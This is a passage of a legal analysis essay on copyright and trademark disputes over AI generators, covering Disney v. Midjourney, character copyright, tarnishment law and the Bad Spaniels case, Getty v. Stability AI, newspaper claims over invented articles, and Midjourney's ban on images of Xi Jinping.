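Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) reproduces Midjourney's pictures of Darth Vader, the Minions and other characters, and calls the service a "virtual vending machine". Subscribers could get such pictures by naming a character and a setting. The law firm Sterne Kessler points out in *The Media Empire Strikes Back* that even a prompt that didn't name a character could produce one of the studios' characters.

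Most earlier copyright suits against AI developers concerned training data. The studios also object to training, but Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that they focus on the pictures users receive. This makes the case unusually relevant to refusal policies, because if the studios win only on the pictures, Midjourney could comply by adding a filter, whereas losing on training might force it to build new models.

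The studios say Midjourney could easily block their characters, since it already blocks violence and nudity. They propose rejecting prompts that request the characters and checking finished images for them. They also say they asked for these measures before suing, and that Midjourney ignored their requests. The company reportedly made $300 million in 2024, so it could presumably have afforded the work.

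Blocking characters is harder than blocking nudity, because the developer needs a list of characters. But Midjourney seems to have done it for a while. In their half of the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), filed jointly with Midjourney, Disney and Universal say that the company launched a video feature after they sued, and that it refused to animate some pictures of their characters. They say Midjourney removed the restriction about two months later and never had one for still images. Midjourney does not respond to this in its half of the filing.

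### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney argues that training on public images is fair use because it teaches the model general concepts. It defends the generated images separately, saying that users write the prompts and that the vast majority of the more than a billion images they have made have nothing to do with the studios. It says many of the images that do show famous characters are criticism or commentary, and others may be ordinary fan art. Midjourney could win on training and still be liable for images of characters such as Darth Vader.

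The fan art argument is stronger for users than for Midjourney. A parent who puts a Minion on a birthday card earns nothing from it and costs Universal very little, while Midjourney charges for its service and draws a Minion for anyone who asks. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court explained that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a court could find the parent's use fair even if it ruled against Midjourney.

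Criticism is a stronger argument against blocking characters by name. A cartoonist who wants to show Mickey Mouse firing animators needs readers to recognise Mickey. A filter that rejects every prompt naming him would block that cartoon as well as the copies Disney has good reason to stop.

A filter can also help a developer's own fair-use defence. In 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully purchased books was fair use. He noted that Anthropic's software kept infringing text from reaching users, and that the authors would have had a different case if it had not.

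Midjourney also accuses the studios of hypocrisy, because their employees use its product and the studios may have trained similar models. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) quotes the company as arguing that such training would be "powerful evidence" that the industry considers it fair. On 15 June 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin mostly refused to make the studios disclose how they use AI. He also let them withhold prompts their lawyers had tried but left out of the complaint.

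Those unused prompts could have shown how hard it was to get a recognisable character. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet worries in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) that the ruling makes it harder to examine how well a developer's safeguards work. Richlin thought the lawyers' prompts mattered little compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works, which the two sides were planning to sample. A fair sample would be better evidence because it would show what ordinary users asked for and received.

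### Does a developer have to stop its users?

If the court decides that Midjourney copies the characters, the company is directly liable unless it has a defence. If it decides that the users do, the studios must rely on secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's infringement.

The Supreme Court narrowed one such theory, contributory liability, in March 2026. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, record companies wanted an internet provider to pay for its customers' piracy. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, the Court held that contributory liability requires intent, which a plaintiff can establish only by showing that the defendant actively induced infringement or that its service has no substantial legitimate use. Knowing about infringement and failing to do more against it is not enough, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court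 Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) explains.

Two of the Midjourney plaintiffs, Disney and Universal, also sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder in the 1970s. They lost in the Supreme Court in 1984, largely because people could use the recorder lawfully. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* compares that dispute with the current one.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim, arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Their complaint alleges that Midjourney used their characters in its marketing. Midjourney replied that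 the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and other people's actions, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Kronstadt does not seem to have ruled by early December, since the case history in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Midjourney* lists no decision.

The studios have already survived a similar challenge in their suit against MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. MiniMax had advertised its product as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and filled its ads with the studios' superheroes. The judge found this enough to let the inducement claim proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

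After *Cox*, a developer that uses Spider-Man to attract subscribers faces a greater risk of contributory liability than one that merely fails to block him. But developers still have a reason to add filters, because Midjourney's motion does not affect the claims of direct infringement or vicarious liability. Vicarious liability depends on whether a company could control the infringement and profited from it, and the nudity filter is useful evidence of control.

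On 29 September Richlin approved an agreement on training data. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must also swear that the company left nothing out, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The studios can then check which of their films and pictures Midjourney copied. The order does not decide whether the copying was legal.

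### When a character has its own copyright

A studio that owns a film does not automatically own each character in it separately. The Ninth Circuit's three-part test from *DC Comics v. Towle*, which the Batmobile passed, determines which characters qualify. In 2025 the same court applied it to another car in *Carroll Shelby Licensing v. Halicki*. "Eleanor" is the name of the Ford Mustangs in *Gone in 60 Seconds* and three other films. Vallens (2026), in *The Character Without an Author*, summarises why it failed. Lightning McQueen, the hero of Pixar's *Cars* and one of the characters in Disney's complaint, is a useful comparison:

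| Requirement | Lightning McQueen | Eleanor |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and conceptual qualities | A race car with a face, a voice and a personality | A car that people drive, with no will or feelings |
| Consistent and recognisable | Red, with a yellow lightning bolt and the number 95 | Yellow and black, grey and black, or rusty and unpainted |
| Especially distinctive | Hard to mistake for another car | Much like sports cars in other action films |
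| Result | Would almost certainly pass | Failed all three parts |

The MiniMax judge accepted, at that early stage, that dozens of the studios' characters met the standard. The Batmobile is a harder case because it can't think or feel, but it has also met the standard, partly because it kept its bat-like look and its role as Batman's crime-fighting car through many redesigns.

The test favours companies that can afford sequels, because a character's consistency has to be shown across several appearances. Denise Daniels, an expert on children's emotional development, created the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each represented an emotion. Daniels said she had pitched them to Disney, which later released *Inside Out*, a film about colour-coded emotions. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the Moodsters had no copyright of their own, partly because their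 names and appearance had changed between versions.

Thinly described characters have the same problem. If a novelist describes a detective only as a tired woman in a grey coat, anyone may generate a character like that. The novelist can still object if someone copies the book's text, and an illustrator can object if someone copies a particular drawing, but neither could reasonably ask a developer to block all characters of that type.

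Vallens raises the possibility that large numbers of AI-generated variations could make a character less consistent and so weaken its copyright. That seems unlikely for Darth Vader, because a court can consult the films. The risk might be greater for a character who has appeared in only one short comic.

### Disney's letters to Google and ByteDance

The Midjourney case has lasted almost 18 months without a decision on infringement. Disney got a faster result from Google. In December 2025, it sent Google a 32-page letter demanding that it stop generating Disney's characters and stop training on Disney's works. Google's Gemini app and Nano Banana image tool had been drawing Yoda, Elsa and Iron Man on request. They then began refusing, citing "concerns from third-party content providers", according to TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters*.

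That message is more informative than most refusals because users learn from it that an outside company objected. Users could still get around the block by uploading a picture of Buzz Lightyear and asking for a toy version of him. Google's image models also still refused few prompts in Sony AI's tests the following March. Google may have blocked only the characters of owners who complained, or it may have applied stricter rules in its consumer apps than in its service for developers.

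Google acted before a court had decided whether the pictures were illegal. This was understandable, since Disney might have sued and users who wanted free pictures of Elsa were unlikely to. Disney was also licensing its characters to OpenAI for Sora that month. TechRadar predicts that users will face different rules on each platform, depending on which owners are negotiating with it. Users cannot learn much about right and wrong from such rules, because the same picture of Elsa may be forbidden in one app and offered as a paid feature in another.

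The studios also reacted quickly to Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The clip that caused the most uproar showed Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, and Disney soon sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Disney does not own either actor's likeness, so the actors would need their own rights or representatives to stop that clip.

### Character.AI and a character's reputation

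In September 2025 Disney sent another letter to Character.AI, a service where users create chatbots that play characters. Disney objected to the copying of its characters, but also complained that some of the bots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children, and that this damaged its reputation. Character.AI removed the bots Disney had identified.

Copyright is poorly suited to this complaint, because a wholesome Elsa bot can infringe as much as an abusive one. Trademark law addresses harm to a brand more directly, through tarnishment. Disney's interest in both cases is commercial, because parents' trust in its characters helps sell films, toys and holidays.

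The children's interest was more urgent than Disney's, but here the two coincided. A child may trust a bot more if it sounds like a favourite princess, so removing it probably did some good. But Disney could demand the removal only of characters it owned. It would have had no grounds to complain about a bot that behaved the same way but played a princess Disney didn't own, though that bot would have been just as dangerous. No rights holder could have objected to a bot playing Alice from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* either, because the book's copyright expired long ago.

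Parents could complain about such bots, but they have no copyright to enforce. Protecting children requires a rule about how any bot may talk to a child, whichever character it plays. A developer that responds only to rights holders could remove every Disney bot and still leave children exposed to most of the danger.

### Independent illustrators

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Midjourney before the studios did, filing a proposed class action against it and other AI companies in January 2023. In June 2025 they were still seeking all of Midjourney's training datasets, while the company argued that they could have only the two named in their complaint, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025).

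That December the artists told the court in *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025) that Midjourney had given only high-level descriptions of how it filtered its training data. The filing gives a trial date of April 2027. The studios reached their agreement on the full training data about 15 months after suing. The artists may have obtained more since, and the two cases differ, but large legal teams probably helped the studios.

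American copyright law also favours owners who register their works early. An owner who registered a work before the infringement began can claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving any loss, and can ask for legal fees. Disney and Universal attached lists of registered works to their complaint. An illustrator who registers only after finding copies generally has to prove actual losses or the infringer's profits, and the resulting award may not cover a lawyer's bill.

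Midjourney criticises the studios for never using its takedown procedure, in which an owner reports specific images by their web addresses. This is a fair criticism of the studios, which could afford to search for copies. An illustrator would have to search more than a billion images and report each copy separately. The studios want a filter that prevents the images from appearing, which would save an illustrator far more work, relative to her income, than it would save them. But a developer is unlikely to filter for a character its staff have never heard of.

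Obscurity partly protects illustrators, because a model that has seen few pictures of a character usually draws it badly. It protects them least when they begin to succeed and their drawings spread online, often before they can afford a lawyer. Other artists are also struggling in court. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta over AI training but let the artist try again (Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*).

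### Characters in the public domain

In the United States, copyright in most works published before 1978 lasts no more than 95 years from publication. The earliest version of Mickey Mouse is already free to use, and the first Superman comic will be in 2034. Features the owner added later stay protected for longer, so a user may draw the 1928 Mickey but not necessarily a more recent one. A filter that blocks the words "Mickey Mouse" cannot distinguish between the two versions.

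Disney's complaint lists Snow White, Aladdin and Mulan among its classic characters, but all three come from older stories. The Brothers Grimm published "Snow White" in 1812, and Mulan comes from a Chinese ballad more than a thousand years old. Disney owns what it added, such as Snow White's costume and face in its 1937 film. If a developer blocked the name "Snow White" in its image generator to satisfy Disney, a teacher could not use the name to request illustrations of the Grimms' story.

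No published test seems to have measured how often this happens. TechRadar names only modern characters as blocked, so its report does not show that Gemini refuses public-domain ones. But the risk exists whenever a developer builds a blocklist from names that owners supply, because owners have little reason to mention characters they don't own. Midjourney is already questioning the studios' rights to some older characters, because early American copyrights could lapse if the owner omitted a copyright notice or failed to renew.

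An owner can demand payment for uses of a character that the law allows, as Arthur Conan Doyle's estate did with Sherlock Holmes. In 2013 most of the Holmes stories were in the public domain, but the estate demanded a licence fee for a book of new ones. It warned the publisher that it worked with booksellers, including Amazon, to remove unlicensed uses. The book's editor, Leslie Klinger, sued. In *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014), a federal appeals court held that anyone could use the character as he appeared in the stories whose copyright had expired, and the estate later had to pay Klinger's legal fees.

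An estate today could send the same demand to an AI developer, which could block the name with less work than researching ten old stories. Klinger had a publisher waiting and a legal right to have a court settle the question. If an image generator refuses to draw Holmes, the user has no similar claim against the developer and will probably just ask for a different detective.

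## Bad Spaniels: brands and the law of tarnishment

Brand owners often welcome free publicity and object only to insults. US law lets owners of the most famous brands sue for dilution by tarnishment, and they can win even if the insult misled nobody. The leading case, about a squeaky dog toy, lasted twelve years.

### Jack Daniel's and the dog toy

VIP Products, an Arizona company, makes rubber toys that parody drinks, including Dos Perros, Smella Arpaw and Doggie Walker. In 2014 it added Bad Spaniels, which copies the shape and black label of a bottle of Jack Daniel's. "Old No. 7" became "Old No. 2", "Tennessee whiskey" became "Tennessee carpet", and the alcohol content became "43% POO BY VOL." The packaging disclaimed any connection with the distillery. Jack Daniel's demanded that VIP stop selling the toy, and VIP asked a court to declare it legal. Jack Daniel's then counterclaimed for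 both confusion and tarnishment. These were the main rulings:

| Year | Court | Confusion | Tarnishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Federal trial court, Arizona | Jack Daniel's won | Jack Daniel's won |
| 2020 | Ninth Circuit | Sent back, with a stricter test to protect free speech | VIP won, because the joke made the use "noncommercial" |
| 2023 | Supreme Court | Sent back, with the ordinary test | Sent back, because a joke that serves as a brand is not exempt on that ground |
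| 2025 | Federal trial court, Arizona | VIP won | Jack Daniel's won |
| 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Not in dispute | VIP won |

The Supreme Court's ruling was narrow. The dilution statute exempts parody, but not when somebody uses the parody as a brand for their own goods. VIP had claimed in its own complaint to own and use the "Bad Spaniels" trademark, so it could not rely on this exemption. The Ninth Circuit had protected the toy under a separate exemption, for noncommercial use. Kagan (2023), writing for a unanimous Court in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*, held that this reading would exempt every parody and so cancel the limit Congress had placed on the parody exemption. The opinion left open how far the noncommercial exemption goes when nobody uses the parody as a brand, as is the case for most people who post AI pictures.

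Justice Sotomayor also warned about surveys, which Jack Daniel's had used to prove confusion. Some respondents thought the toy's maker must have needed permission, which is a mistake about the law rather than about who made the toy. If courts gave such answers too much weight, Sotomayor wrote, brands rich enough to commission surveys would have an "effective veto over mockery".

Back in Arizona, the trial judge found in January 2025 that the toy was unlikely to confuse anyone but did tarnish the whiskey, as IPKat (2025) reports. He relied on Itamar Simonson, an expert witness for Jack Daniel's, who treated a brand as a network of associations in people's memories. Simonson testified that the toy had added defecation to the brand's network, and that people feel disgust at any food or drink they associate with defecation.

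The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 August 2026. Smith (2026), in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties*, held that Jack Daniel's had to prove fame separately for each of its marks. It had done so for its name and its bottle. Jack Daniel's had been the best-selling whiskey in the United States since 1997, and by its own records about 98% of consumers recognised the brand when prompted. But it had not proved fame for "Old No. 7", so the court disregarded the toy's "Old No. 2" as a mark. The court also disregarded "43% POO BY VOL." because a statement of alcohol content is not a trademark. That left the name "Bad Spaniels" and the look of the bottle, and Jack Daniel's had conceded that the name does not refer to faeces.

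Tushnet (2026), in *not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs?*, identifies the trial court's main legal error as its failure to separate famous marks from the rest. Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, represented other academics in the appeal. Separating them is an odd way to read a joke, since a shopper sees the whole label at once. But the result does not depend on separating them, because Smith also considered all the toilet humour together and still found too little evidence of harm.

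Simonson had not tested Bad Spaniels on anyone. He accepted that no consumer would think the whiskey contained faeces, and his general research concerned disgust at things people eat and drink. Smith called applying that research to a dog toy "pure conjecture". Simonson had also ignored that the toy was an obvious parody. A parody works only if people notice how it differs from the original, and people who get the joke have less reason to think worse of the whiskey. Under the ruling, parody is not a complete defence for a product that uses the joke as its brand, but a court must consider it.

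Brand owners still have a claim against some uses. Smith mentions a Virginia case in which the court found that "NEWPROT" cigarettes, which may have contained synthetic marijuana, were likely to tarnish Newport. A buyer who had a bad experience with those cigarettes might think less of Newport, even after noticing the different spelling.

Goldman, in *It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks*, expects trademark owners to have difficulty winning if this standard lasts. He also thinks Jack Daniel's spending on the case makes sense only as an attempt to intimidate future parodists, since the toy alone could hardly have mattered to the company. That is a guess about motive, but the lawsuit deters parodists whatever the motive was. VIP had a line of parody toys to defend, but someone with one funny picture would probably delete it after the first cease-and-desist letter. An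 AI developer could avoid the letter by blocking the logo.

### How much harm the owner must prove

Jack Daniel's did not have to show that it had lost any customers. It might have needed much stronger evidence under the original federal dilution law, which Congress passed in 1995 and which took effect in 1996.

The change began with a shop in Elizabethtown, Kentucky, where Victor and Cathy Moseley sold lingerie and adult novelties under the name Victor's Secret. An army colonel saw their advertisement, disliked it and alerted the chain Victoria's Secret. After the chain complained, the Moseleys renamed the shop Victor's Little Secret. In *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the statute required actual dilution, although the trademark owner did not need to prove lost sales. The advertisement had made the colonel think of Victoria's Secret, but he was angry at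 the Moseleys and thought no worse of the chain.

Congress rejected this standard three years later in the *Trademark Dilution Revision Act of 2006*, which lets the owner of a famous mark stop a use that is "likely to cause" dilution, even without actual economic injury. When the Moseleys' case returned to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in 2010, the majority held that selling sex-related products under a name clearly linked to a famous one creates a strong inference of tarnishment. The facts had not changed since 2003, but the Moseleys now effectively had to disprove the harm, and they lost.

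The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Famous, Distinctive Marks* describes how, before the 2006 Act, some owners invoked the law for marks that were not famous enough and others used it to suppress parody and criticism. The Act made tarnishment easier to prove, but only for owners of marks that the general public across the United States widely recognises, and it named parody among the exemptions.

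How much evidence "likely" requires is still disputed. ILN IP Insider's *The Theory of Dilution Crosses the Pond* (2026) argues that some American courts find dilution merely because people associate two marks, without finding the harm that the statute requires, and so in effect import the European rule against free-riding on a brand's reputation. The Bad Spaniels ruling supports that criticism, but it does not clearly contradict the Sixth Circuit. Smith accepted that using a famous mark on something pornographic may tarnish it, so a sex shop with a punning name might still lose in California.

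### A cola brand and a local bakery

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a bottle of a world-famous cola, with the real logo and a set of rotten teeth floating inside, and posts the result as a joke. A soft drink company later puts a similar picture and a punning name on its own bottles. Another user generates a photorealistic tray of mouldy loaves under the sign of a bakery in the same town. *15 U.S.C. § 1125(c)* would probably apply to the three pictures as follows:

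| Element | Cola joke posted online | Cola joke as another drink's brand | Fake photograph of the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous mark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use of a mark in commerce | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Association through similar marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely harm to reputation | Doubtful | Possible | Quite likely |
| Exemption | Parody, and probably noncommercial use | None | Probably noncommercial use |

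To decide whether a mark is famous, a court can consider how widely its owners have advertised it, how much they sell under it, how many people recognise it and whether it is on the federal register. The mark has to be a household name. Courts reject "niche fame", so a national supplier's mark would fail even if every professional baker knew it. Many states have their own dilution laws, which often require fame only within the state, but a bakery known in only one town would usually fail that test too.

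Use in commerce is the hardest element to apply to a picture. The person who posts the cola joke is not selling anything, and would have a good argument that the joke is noncommercial even if they sold prints of it. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit rejected Mattel's dilution claim over "Barbie Girl", a pop song that mocks the company's doll and sold millions of copies. The court held that the song was noncommercial speech because it did more than propose a sale. Kagan's ruling still allows that reasoning when the joke is not also used as a brand.

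News reporting and commentary are separately exempt, so a newspaper could illustrate an article about sugar with the rotten teeth, even though newspapers are commercial products.

The fair use exemption also covers "facilitation" of fair use. Courts have had little reason to consider how this applies to image generators, but it seems to help a developer whose tool draws a lawful parody. If the user's cola joke is fair use, providing the tool to make it should usually be exempt too. The developer would have a weaker argument if it used the picture in its own advertisements.

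Tarnishment is also a modest threat because a trademark owner who wins gets an injunction but can recover money only if the defendant wilfully intended to harm the mark's reputation. A developer whose model draws whatever users request seldom has that intention. Studios can threaten much larger copyright claims, and this difference may help explain why most models in the Sony test refused so few requests for logos.

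The bakery has probably suffered the most harm but has no dilution claim. Few people will stop drinking cola because of a picture of teeth, since they have a settled opinion of the brand and can see that it is a joke. A newcomer to the town may know nothing about the bakery except what the fake photograph seems to show. The owner could sue for defamation if people took the picture as fact, but would first have to find out who made it.

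The tarnishment statute makes more sense as a way to protect a very expensive asset, the associations a company has paid to attach to its name, than as a way to protect businesses from damaging falsehoods. But companies that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on advertising are also the ones best able to answer a joke.

### Experiments on tarnishment

Courts have often assumed that linking a brand with sex or drugs makes people like it less. Researchers can test this assumption by showing the offending use to one group but not another, then comparing what the two groups think of the brand.

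In *Testing Tarnishment in Trademark and Copyright Law*, Christopher Buccafusco, Paul Heald and Wen Bu report two experiments using pornographic versions of popular films. If the tarnishment theory is right, people who have seen a poster for the pornographic version should value the original less. They found little evidence of this, and some evidence that the originals became slightly more attractive. Bedi and Reibstein's *Measuring Trademark Dilution by Tarnishment* (2020) also treats the harm as something to measure rather than presume.

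*Trademark Tarnishmyths* (Linford, Sevier and Willis, 2023) presents the broadest challenge to tarnishment theory. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the researchers ran two experiments that associated famous marks with sex, drugs or sacrilege. Very religious participants rated food from the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A as less tasty in the test condition than in the control, which supported the theory. The chain closes on Sundays for religious reasons, so these customers may expect more from it. But conservative participants who saw drug-related material about Skittles rated the sweets as more wholesome than the control group did, an effect the researchers call "burnishment".

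Linford and colleagues conclude that the evidence of harm may be weakest in the cases where courts have been readiest to presume it. The findings that drug jokes helped a sweet brand and that sacrilege hurt a restaurant are weak evidence, because both came from subgroups, and anyone who compares enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. The general lack of clear harm is more informative, because the researchers chose the kinds of association that judges expect to be damaging.

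The experiments may still underestimate some harm. Participants saw the material briefly and answered questions soon afterwards, but an image generator lets thousands of people post variations on the same insult for months. The test brands were also very well known, and opinions about a new restaurant are probably easier to change than opinions about Skittles. The new restaurant could not bring a federal tarnishment claim anyway.

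The results weaken the case for developers to refuse every unflattering picture of a brand. A realistic photograph of a contaminated drink is different, because customers might take it as fact and be frightened. A filter could try to block false depictions like this and allow obvious jokes, although it would sometimes confuse the two.

### Is tarnishment law constitutional?

Tarnishment law forbids some uses that make a brand look bad but none that make it look good. VIP argued that this violates the First Amendment, and the federal government joined the case to defend the statute. The trial judge ruled in 2025 that VIP had raised the argument too late. The Ninth Circuit did not need to decide the question because VIP won on other grounds.

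The objection builds on two Supreme Court decisions about trademark registration. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court struck down a ban on registering marks that disparage people, so an Asian American rock band could register its name, The Slants. In *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), which concerned a clothing brand called FUCT, the Court struck down a similar ban on "immoral" or "scandalous" marks. Each ban favoured some viewpoints over others, which the government is almost never allowed to do.

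Tarnishment restricts speech more severely than those bans did. The Slants could perform under their name without registering it, but the trial court's injunctions prohibited VIP from selling its toy. Kagan does not answer this objection in her opinion either. She justifies trademark law's limits on speech on the grounds that the public has an interest in not being fooled about who made a product, but a tarnishment claim can succeed when nobody is fooled. Tushnet announced a brief in 2025 arguing that this part of the law is unconstitutional.

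Defenders of tarnishment law can point to *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). Steve Elster wanted to register the phrase "Trump too small" for T-shirts, but the trademark statute forbids registering a living person's name without their written consent. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this rule. Justice Thomas reasoned that trademark law has always had to consider what a mark says, and that restrictions on names have a long history. On this view, protecting a company's goodwill is another traditional purpose of trademark law that has long coexisted with the First Amendment.

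The comparison is weak on the most important point, which is viewpoint. The names rule would also have stopped Elster from registering "Trump is wonderful", so it did not depend on his opinion of Trump. Tarnishment does depend on viewpoint, since a toy that praised Jack Daniel's could hardly have tarnished it. Dilution law also has a much shorter history. Massachusetts passed the first state dilution law in 1947, whereas courts were already deciding disputes over personal names in trademarks in the nineteenth century.

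A better defence is that some tarnishment has little to do with opinions. In 1979 a New York court stopped a pornographic film whose star wore a uniform like that of the Dallas Cowboys Cheerleaders. The possible harm to the team was the same even if the film's makers admired the cheerleaders. This defence works for shoddy or pornographic products, which the brand's owner would object to whatever their message, but it works badly for parody, because the alleged harm comes from the ridicule itself. A court could therefore uphold the law for NEWPROT cigarettes and strike it down for parody.

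*Elster* also matters to people whom an AI image might depict, though less than its subject suggests. The rule gave Trump a veto over registering the trademark, but Elster could still sell the T-shirts. The same clause protects a dead president's name only while his widow is alive, which is unusual in this area of law because it ties the protection to someone who might mind how the name is used.

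### Getty's watermarks

In the cola example the user requests the brand, but a model can also produce a brand nobody requested. Getty Images licenses photographs and prints a "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark across its previews. Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, was trained on many of these previews, and early versions sometimes added a distorted watermark to new pictures. Getty sued in London, partly over its trade marks.

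In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court ruled on 4 November 2025 that some of these watermarks infringed. She described the findings as historic and extremely limited in scope. They concerned older versions of the model, and Getty had not shown that anyone in Britain had obtained a watermark from the later ones.

Getty lost its separate claim that the watermarks had damaged the reputation of its marks. British law lets more brand owners make this claim than American law does. A mark needs a reputation only among a significant part of the public for that kind of product, so a company known mainly to publishers and designers could qualify. But a claimant still needs evidence of damage, and Getty did not have enough. Its customers had little reason to stop buying photographs because of a garbled watermark on an ugly picture, even if it looked embarrassing.

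Stability had argued that users were responsible for the pictures because they wrote the prompts. The judge disagreed because Stability had trained the model and controlled its training data. This seems right for watermarks, since hardly anyone who requests a picture wants a stock-photo company's name across it, and users have no practical way to prevent it. The reasoning applies less well when a user deliberately requests a logo.

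Refusals would not have helped Getty much, because "a Japanese garden" is a harmless prompt. Stability could have checked generated images for watermarks or removed watermarked pictures from the training data.

### Newspapers and invented articles

Chatbots also attach real newspapers' names to articles that never existed. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, mainly over copyright, but its complaint includes a dilution claim. It describes a model that cited a nonexistent Times article linking orange juice to a type of lymphoma. In April 2024 the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers brought a similar suit. According to their complaint, one answer falsely credited the Chicago Tribune with recommending an infant lounger that its maker had recalled after babies died, and another falsely credited the Denver Post with publishing research showing that smoking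 can cure asthma.

These examples fit the idea of tarnishment better than Bad Spaniels does, because the invented article is not a joke and a reader who believes the asthma story may trust the Denver Post less for years. But some of the papers may not be famous enough to qualify. The New York Times is probably a household name, whereas the Denver Post and the Orlando Sentinel, another plaintiff, may be too regional.

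Other publishers rely more on claims of false origin, which do not require a famous trademark. Fourteen of them sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in February 2025. They allege that when its chatbot was asked for a Guardian article about survivors of the 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, it mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia and presented the result as the Guardian's work. The publishers of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024, claiming both false origin and dilution.

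| Case | Claims over names or marks | Decision | Who "uses" the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty v. Stability AI (UK) | Infringement and damage to reputation | November 2025: Getty won on some watermarks and lost on reputation | The developer |
| Daily News v. Microsoft and OpenAI | Dilution | April 2025: the claim can proceed | Not settled |
| Publishers v. Cohere | Infringement and false origin | November 2025: the claims can proceed | Plausibly the developer |
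| Dow Jones v. Perplexity | False origin and dilution | August 2025: the case can stay in New York | Not considered |

None of these American decisions found a developer liable, and the Perplexity ruling concerned only where the publishers could sue. The Cohere ruling is the most useful on the question of who uses a mark, because the judge refused to dismiss the trademark claims. To do so, she had to accept that Cohere itself might plausibly be using the publishers' names.

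Developers can reasonably reply to a dilution claim that a chatbot naming the Denver Post does not sell its own service under that name, so it arguably refers to the newspaper instead of using its mark. The statute exempts such fair references. A reference to an article that never existed is harder to call fair, but it still may not be the sort of branding Congress had in mind.

False origin looks like the better claim for most newspapers. The U.S. Code's *False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden* lets anyone sue who is likely to be harmed by a misleading statement about who made or approved a product. A small-town weekly could use it, although it could never prove fame. The paper would have to show that readers were likely to believe the attribution, but if they weren't, the paper probably suffered little harm. Warnings that chatbots make mistakes may help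 the developer, as they helped OpenAI against Mark Walters.

The user also plays a larger part in the cola joke than in these cases. A user who asks for rotten teeth in a cola bottle chooses both the brand and the insult, and can decide whether to sell the picture. A user who asks whether smoking helps asthma has not asked for an invented Denver Post article, so the developer is more plausibly responsible for it. The developer can reduce that risk without refusing the question, by checking that an article exists before citing it. Refusing the cola picture would remove a much smaller legal risk and would mostly inconvenience people who want to comment on sugar.

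## Midjourney's ban on Xi Jinping: protection without a legal right

In 2022 Midjourney, which Disney later sued for generating images of its characters, began blocking images of Xi Jinping, China's president, and of no other world leader. Unlike a cola company, which can cite a statute, Xi has practically no claim in an American court over a satirical picture, because the First Amendment protects satire of politicians.

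PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes a test of the rule. Midjourney fulfilled a request for a photorealistic Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters. When the testers put Xi's name in the same prompt, they got a warning that users who evaded the filter could lose access. Midjourney therefore protected Xi, who had no realistic legal claim, but drew characters owned by Disney, which had a strong one.

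David Holz, Midjourney's founder and chief executive, explained the ban in a chat with users. He said he wanted to "minimize drama" and thought that strangers trolling China helped nobody. According to Fox News, he said the company imposed the ban only after users had abused the tool. He also wrote that satire would "endanger people in china from using the service", which could mean that Chinese users might get into trouble or that China might block Midjourney.

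Danger to users would be a serious reason for the ban. Midjourney could have blocked the images only in China, but that might not have removed the risk, because most users' pictures were visible to everyone. But a ban made for this reason also rewards intolerance, because the more harshly a government punishes satire, the more its leader is protected from satire by people it does not govern.

Techdirt notes that Midjourney also restricted other terms, including "Afghanistan", and that Holz would not publish the list. Users could find out who else was protected only by trying names.

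### Protection at election time

By 13 March 2024 Midjourney was also blocking images of Biden and Donald Trump (O'Brien, 2024, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*). Holz called this temporary and told users, "I don't really care about political speech." Earlier that month the Center for Countering Digital Hate had reported that Midjourney produced election disinformation in 65% of the Center's tests, the worst result of the four tools tested.

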